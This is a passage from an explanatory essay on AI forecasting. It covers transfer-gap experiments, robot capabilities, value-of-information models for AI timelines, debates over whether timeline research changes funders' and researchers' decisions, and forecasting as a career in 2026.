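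Barnett used a 2.8-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of language models whose makers saved copies at many stages of pre-training. He took 15 of these copies and fine-tuned each on ten different amounts of data from five sources, which made 750 runs. One source was an encyclopedia of invented characters that GPT-3.5 had written for the study. The formula fitted the results as follows:

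| Fine-tuning data | G | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.570 | 0.123 | 0.538 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.367 |
| Enron company emails | 0.595 | 0.159 | 1.373 |
| Domestic cat genome | 0.548 | 0.228 | 2.677 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | 1.758 |

With unlimited pre-training, the error that more fine-tuning data could still remove is G·f^−β. At f = 1,000, this is about 1.10 nats for the encyclopedia and 0.11 for the mathematics papers. Doubling the fine-tuning data cuts this error by about 8% (0.09 nats) for the encyclopedia and 4% (0.004 nats) for the mathematics papers, so the reduction in nats is about twenty times as large for the encyclopedia.

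More pre-training would barely help with the encyclopedia. By the last saved copy of the model, the pre-training term, A·p^−α, had fallen to about 0.05, compared with a G of 2.57. For the mathematics papers the term was about 0.04, but unlimited pre-training could still remove about a fifth of the reducible error.

The cat genome had a smaller gap than the statistics textbook, even though a model trained mostly on text should transfer badly to DNA. Barnett attributes this to the genome containing little structure for the model to learn, as its high E suggests. A model fine-tuned on random digits would also show a small gap, because it only has to learn that the digits are random. A small gap alone therefore doesn't show that pre-training taught the model something useful, since there may have been little to learn.

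The study was also limited to one model size. Earlier work found that larger models transfer better, so the gaps might shrink with scale. Four of the five sources were text, and none came from robots. Barnett describes f sometimes as tokens and sometimes as data points, so its unit is unclear. His estimate of the total compute makes sense only if f counts tokens, but he trained in batches that would suit passages of up to 256 tokens each. A value of 1,000 could therefore mean less than two pages of text or a few hundred pages.

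In the paper, Barnett only speculated about robots, so he did not answer the question from his talk. The paper did support his claim that researchers can study transfer with existing tools. He estimated that all 750 runs together took less than a millionth of the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3 70B.

### Mathematicians before robots

In the talk, Barnett described a possible future with world-class AI mathematicians before robots as reliable as a three- or four-year-old child. Live Science, in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Earlier in 2026, according to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points.

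Robots are much less advanced. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) examined what autonomous robots could do. Robots already pick and move items commercially in warehouses, and roboticists interviewed for the review put their reliability above 99%. Physical Intelligence's robots folded T-shirts and shorts successfully 95% of the time, but harder items such as jeans only 75% of the time. They averaged about 52% success on a set of difficult tasks that included unlocking a door with a key. No robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a PC case or cook a complete pasta dish.

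Rivière and Denain conclude that the main bottleneck is transfer to new objects, places and tasks, which most demonstrations never test. Transfer matters less in a warehouse, where the operator can arrange the building around the robot, than in a home, which keeps changing. Robots that only move around do better, partly because small errors in position rarely matter and training in simulation carries over more reliably. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also finds that robots struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving cars a notable exception.

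Pre-training does help, however. In 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, the Toyota Research Institute found that a pre-trained model nearly always matched or beat models trained on a single task. Every leading company working on the hardest tasks in Rivière and Denain's review now starts from a pre-trained model, but they all still need task-specific data to get the best results.

Researchers have since measured how far video of people can replace data from robots. *EgoScale* (2026) found that more first-person video, with detailed tracking of people's hands, consistently improved the performance of robots with dexterous hands. In *HumanScale* (2026), the error in predicting robot actions fell without levelling off as pre-training grew from 100 to 5,000 hours of human video. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) extends the range to 50,000 hours. *EgoStudy* (2026) found better transfer from varied recordings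 that show whole tasks and come with detailed descriptions.

These experiments address Barnett's question much more directly than his own study did, and they suggest that human video can replace a good deal of robot data. But the robots still needed some robot data, and the researchers carefully selected or annotated much of the video, which makes it more expensive than the ordinary internet video Barnett had in mind. Lower prediction error also does not guarantee reliability, because a robot can predict most movements well and still drop a glass. And because the error was still falling after 5,000 hours of video, we can't tell where it will level off, which is what G would measure.

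## How much forecasts change decisions

If a robotics company knew the size of the transfer gap, it could tell whether to spend its money on robot data or more pre-training. Barnett's argument depends on there being many cases like this, in which an answer leads someone to a better choice. The value of information is how much better that choice is, so it is zero if they would make the same choice whatever the answer.

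### A funder who doesn't know the date

In December 2022 Tristan Cook applied this idea to AI timelines by modelling a funder deciding how quickly to spend money on reducing AI risk. Saved money earns a return, but the funder may still be holding it when AGI arrives. The funder is unsure whether timelines are short, with a median AGI date of 2027, or medium, with a median of 2039. Cook calculated the best spending schedule for each timeline, and how well each schedule would do if the other timeline were true. The scores are probabilities that AGI goes well, with a discount for later dates.

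| | If timelines are short | If timelines are medium | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule for short timelines | 0.213 | 0.127 | 0.170 |
| Schedule for medium timelines | 0.178 | 0.172 | 0.175 |
| Correct schedule every time | 0.213 | 0.172 | 0.1925 |

The calculations below are an illustration built on Cook's figures, and they assume the funder can choose only between these two schedules. At even odds, the medium schedule is slightly better, averaging 0.175. A funder who learned the truth before choosing would average 0.1925, or 10% more.

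Real forecasters make mistakes, so suppose one names the correct timeline 70% of the time. If the forecaster says "short", the short schedule is worth 0.7 × 0.213 + 0.3 × 0.127, or 0.187, and the medium one only 0.176, so the funder switches. If the forecaster says "medium", the funder keeps the medium schedule and expects 0.174. The average is about 0.181, which is 3% better than having no forecast. The forecast improves the funder's decision only if it is right at least a little over 56% of the time. At 55%, it has no value because the funder would keep the medium schedule even after hearing "short".

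Cook found that people who are very confident and wrong gain the most from learning the truth. Moving from certainty in the wrong timeline to certainty in the right one improves the score by 20% if timelines are short and 35% if they are medium. But a funder who is 90% sure of either timeline expects to gain only about 2% from learning the truth, because they think they are probably right already. Confident funders therefore have little reason to pay for a forecast, even if they are wrong.

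The value of a forecast also depends on who is making the decision. Cook's other model covers teams that can either build up their skills and staff or use them on AI risk immediately. With its figures, perfect knowledge is worth about 6% at even odds, and the forecaster who is right 70% of the time is worth nothing. Building capacity is so valuable when there is time for it that a team should give it up only if the forecaster advising against it is right at least 77% of the time.

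These figures depend on Cook's guesses about the inputs. A real funder could also choose a schedule between the two, which would probably beat 0.175 without any forecast, so perfect knowledge would add less. A weak forecast could then shift spending slightly. The calculation also leaves out the effort spent on forecasting. A researcher who spends one of ten remaining working years on timelines has to be 11% more productive in the other nine to make up for it, although many funders can use the same published forecast.

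Cook's two medians are twelve years apart, a much larger gap than the three years Barnett dismissed. In Cook's model, changing the odds by less than ten percentage points brings almost no benefit, which fits Barnett's view that small differences in dates matter little.

### Actions that work on any timeline

Many real choices may vary less with the forecast than Cook's schedules do. Brundage, who was working on AI policy at OpenAI, argued this in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (2022). He and his colleagues had been highly confident that language and image generation would improve a lot between 2020 and 2022, but this had not helped them prepare very much. Someone still had to examine each system's risks, coordinate with other organisations and alert people who had ignored the earlier forecasts. Brundage accepted that people should act differently if AGI is one year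 away than if it is a hundred years away. But he thought that within a more reasonable range, the world needs better risk assessment, serious regulation and competent people in government whatever the date.

One commenter replied that the largest spending decisions do depend on dates. If a project helps only when AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the chance of that justifies spending twice as much on it. Brundage granted that funding a preferred AI laboratory might depend more on timelines than the policy work he had in mind. A technical researcher said that timelines affected which alignment problems to work on, and guessed that this was true for a quarter to a half of safety researchers. Brundage's experience is good evidence about policy staff preparing for the next model, but weaker evidence about people who must commit money or years of work in advance.

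Brundage later changed his mind, for a different reason. In 2022 he had thought that forecasts had already had most of the persuasive effect they could have. He now thinks that most policymakers won't act unless a problem seems urgent, so someone has to explain credibly why it is. His advice also came to depend on when AGI will arrive. Brundage's *Time's Up For AI Policy* (2024) urges people who can improve AI governance to do so immediately or within months, and not to plan for an impact several years away, which would be poor advice if AGI were thirty years off.

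Urgency may not persuade policymakers either. Seifert writes in *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency* that they constantly hear from advocates with detailed forecasts of catastrophe in the next few years, and that their priorities depend more on what their staff and a handful of confidants believe. If so, a forecast might still influence them through the staff who have time to read it.

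Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development. In 2025 she argued that a plan is probably too fragile if every new forecast upsets it. She preferred actions that work on many timelines, such as campaigning for a pause. She also said people were abandoning good projects because their benefits might not peak until 2029.

Commenters listed choices that do depend on AI timelines. Someone who wants to influence the American government needs to know whether the current administration will make the key decisions. A student has to decide whether a long degree is worth the years away from the field, and a philanthropist has to decide whether to spend now or save. A campaign for a pause might also do better at one time than another. Elmore accepted that career planning was one of the better reasons to think about timelines, but she thought trying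 to time a pause was overcomplicated, because campaigning early builds support for later.

Her advice is sensible for someone who keeps changing course. But an action can be reasonable on every timeline without being the best on any of them. Finding out whether an action is robust also requires working out how it would fare in several different futures, which is forecasting in Barnett's broad sense.

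*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. According to the paper, outreach to school students and support for politicians in junior offices are worth much more if full automation comes at either of the two later dates. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are worth most in the 2027 scenario.

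The note also estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30% to 50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, mainly because a small group is less likely to seize extreme power. So reducing takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline does as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well achieve that larger reduction on the 2027 timeline. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so short a time. The estimates are rough, and the publisher offers the note with limited confidence, but they show how the same forecast can lead a researcher and a funder to different decisions.

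### Planning for a wide range of dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests a way to act without settling when transformative AI will arrive. His own median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon, has a wide distribution. It implies a 28% chance that AI matching top experts at almost everything will arrive during the current presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability.

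Ord concludes that society should hedge against transformative AI arriving early, while some people continue with slow projects such as founding a research field or finishing a PhD. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving before then. By that estimate, a book loses about a fifth of its expected value, which is not enough reason to avoid writing it.

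A critic of the essay agreed that the range is wide but thought most people should focus on short timelines. The critic gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The critic also expected work aimed at early dates to remain useful if AI came later, whereas work aimed at later dates would be less useful if AI came early.

Neither of them needs a precise date, but both need to know how likely AI is to arrive in the next few years, and how much good someone can do if it does and if it doesn't. Barnett's concession about dates therefore holds up if it means that moving a median forecast from 2035 to 2038 rarely matters. Timelines still matter, because raising the chance of arrival within five years from 20% to 50% could change how someone should spend those years.

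### What the money has bought

Forecasting also has to compete with other work. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered a prize of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its forecasts about AI. In November 2022 a writer on the EA Forum objected to the prize, pointing out that someone could predict everything about AGI perfectly without making it any safer. Research on solutions also tends to teach people things that are useful for forecasting, while forecasting teaches them less about solutions.

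The best reply was that the fund might decide to spend almost all its money on AI if the prize changed its estimates enough. One good argument could then have redirected far more work than its author could have done alone. Nobody found out whether this would happen, because the fund collapsed that month along with its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The objection is strongest for a talented safety researcher when no large funder is waiting for their forecasts.

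In 2026, Marcus Abramovitch argued more broadly that forecasting had produced almost no visible results, though he estimated that effective altruists had put nearly $100 million into it. For that much money, he expected results like the lives saved by malaria charities or the hens that no longer live in cages. He thought the community kept funding forecasting because it had become part of the culture and was fun. Abramovitch had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market, for about a year, and he has also invested in Mechanize, the company Barnett co-founded.

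Josh Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), agreed with many of the criticisms. He said forecasting was still far from what he had hoped, and that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress. But he argued that much of forecasting's influence is confidential. He said FRI has informed AI companies' policies on how to handle more capable models and has advised senior American national security officials, but can share most of the details only with its funders.

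Critics replied that forecasts can influence decisions without improving them. One argued that the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk, about 1% in the XPT, could have made the companies' policies worse. Another noticed that nearly all of Rosenberg's examples were about AI, and concluded that funders should compare FRI with the other AI safety work they could fund.

Some of Abramovitch's complaints don't apply to Epoch. He objects to funding platforms and software instead of answers, to markets on trivial questions, and to the game-like pleasure of moving a probability from 57% to 53%. Epoch mostly collects data, runs tests and builds models, and it isn't on his list of grant recipients. He also says people should start with a problem and then look for a tool, which Barnett did in 2023 by tying each question to a choice. But Abramovitch's main demand, for evidence that a forecast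 led to a better decision, applies to Epoch as much as to any prediction market. Rosenberg suggested Epoch as a fair comparison for FRI, since both produce information whose benefits are widely spread and hard to measure.

### Looking for a changed decision

Brundage said in 2022 that he would reconsider if he saw several cases of people reasonably changing their plans because of research on timelines, which is also a fair test of Barnett's argument.

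Plenty of evidence shows that people read Epoch. Epoch AI (2026) lists 107 notable mentions in 2025, including some in publications from the US Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency. A citation shows that a writer found a number useful, but the writer might have reached the same conclusion without it.

Other people use Epoch's work in their own analysis. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, wrote that AI timelines are "a key crux" for its AI grantmaking strategy, and that his team often took values from Epoch's reports when updating its timelines analysis. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used Epoch's capabilities index to estimate recent software progress for a forecasting model. According to Rohin Shah, a method developed with Epoch for comparing scores across benchmarks supports many decisions about internal models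 at Google DeepMind.

Muehlhauser's statement matters most, because it shows that a large funder thinks its strategy depends on timelines. He doesn't say that Epoch's figures changed a grant. A report on German computing strategy relied on Epoch's data, and one of the people behind it says it informed conversations with senior policymakers, but not that the data changed a decision. Epoch collected these testimonials from people who like its work.

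Payment is somewhat better evidence than praise that forecasts influence decisions. Epoch carried out 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute paid it to interview researchers about automating AI research, according to the institute's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. The buyers evidently expected to learn something, but they may not have acted differently afterwards.

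The closest thing to a documented case of a forecast changing a decision comes from FRI. Forecasters in the XPT expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks didn't explain why they disagreed about AI's effects. Rosenberg says this partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and that the funder's public announcement cites the tournament. Outsiders can check the announcement, but the rest of the account comes from FRI, which benefits from it, and Coefficient Giving might have invited the proposals anyway.

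Individuals have changed course more visibly, and not always for the better. Ord used to think there was no time to write another book before AI transformed the world, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. Elmore has met people who treat a PhD as obviously ruled out. In both cases beliefs about timing affected plans, but people had reduced a wide range of possible dates to a single deadline, which more careful forecasting would have avoided.

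Barnett's own advice better illustrates what he had in mind. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, he predicts that governments will probably regulate AI substantially without any special effort from effective altruists, so he urges them to work on making the regulation good rather than on making sure it happens. This forecast is about society's response and gives no date for AGI, but it still changes what a campaigner should do. Nobody has recorded how many people followed the recommendation.

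The evidence is thin by Brundage's test. It consists of one partly documented institutional decision, some personal decisions of mixed quality, and many cases in which decision-makers used a forecast but its effect is unknown. Some evidence must be missing because of confidentiality and because it is hard to show what a funder would otherwise have done. Think tanks have the same problem. But a researcher who leaves safety work for forecasting definitely gives something up, for a benefit that nobody has measured well.

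### Forecasting as a career in 2026

Barnett called AI forecasting "pretty neglected" in 2023. By the end of 2025, Epoch had 21 full-time staff. It spent $5 million that year, 70% more than in 2024, and raised $10.3 million. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it was still growing in October 2026, with openings in research, design, product and media.

Other groups, including FRI, Forethought and the AI Futures Project, now work on Barnett's questions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment on how much faster researchers work when they use better models. People had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using Opus 4.6 got in eight. Experiments like this could eventually supply the data that the debate over an intelligence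 explosion lacks.

The field is less neglected than it was but still small. In January 2026 Epoch was trying to raise another $3 million and said it could use $10 million beyond that. It listed three-month investigations it was ready to start once funded, including one on whether a shortage of training data will limit scaling. This suggests that a lack of money is holding back some of the work, so a donor might add more than another applicant would. These figures don't show whether forecasting is more neglected than safety research.

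AI is also starting to do parts of the job. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts, according to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*. In a follow-up the next month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even the newer models did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee.

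Judgmental forecasting may change sooner. Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, and FRI's tests suggested that AI could match the best human forecasters within about a year if trends continued. A newcomer would therefore do better to learn to choose questions, design experiments and spot bad data than to practise assigning probabilities.

Someone who can already do those things could be useful at Epoch or METR immediately, but anyone who would first need a four-year PhD is betting that the open-ended work will still require people in 2030. Hong and colleagues write that when Epoch's Anson Ho first tried to hand his own tasks to AI, it failed every one, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.
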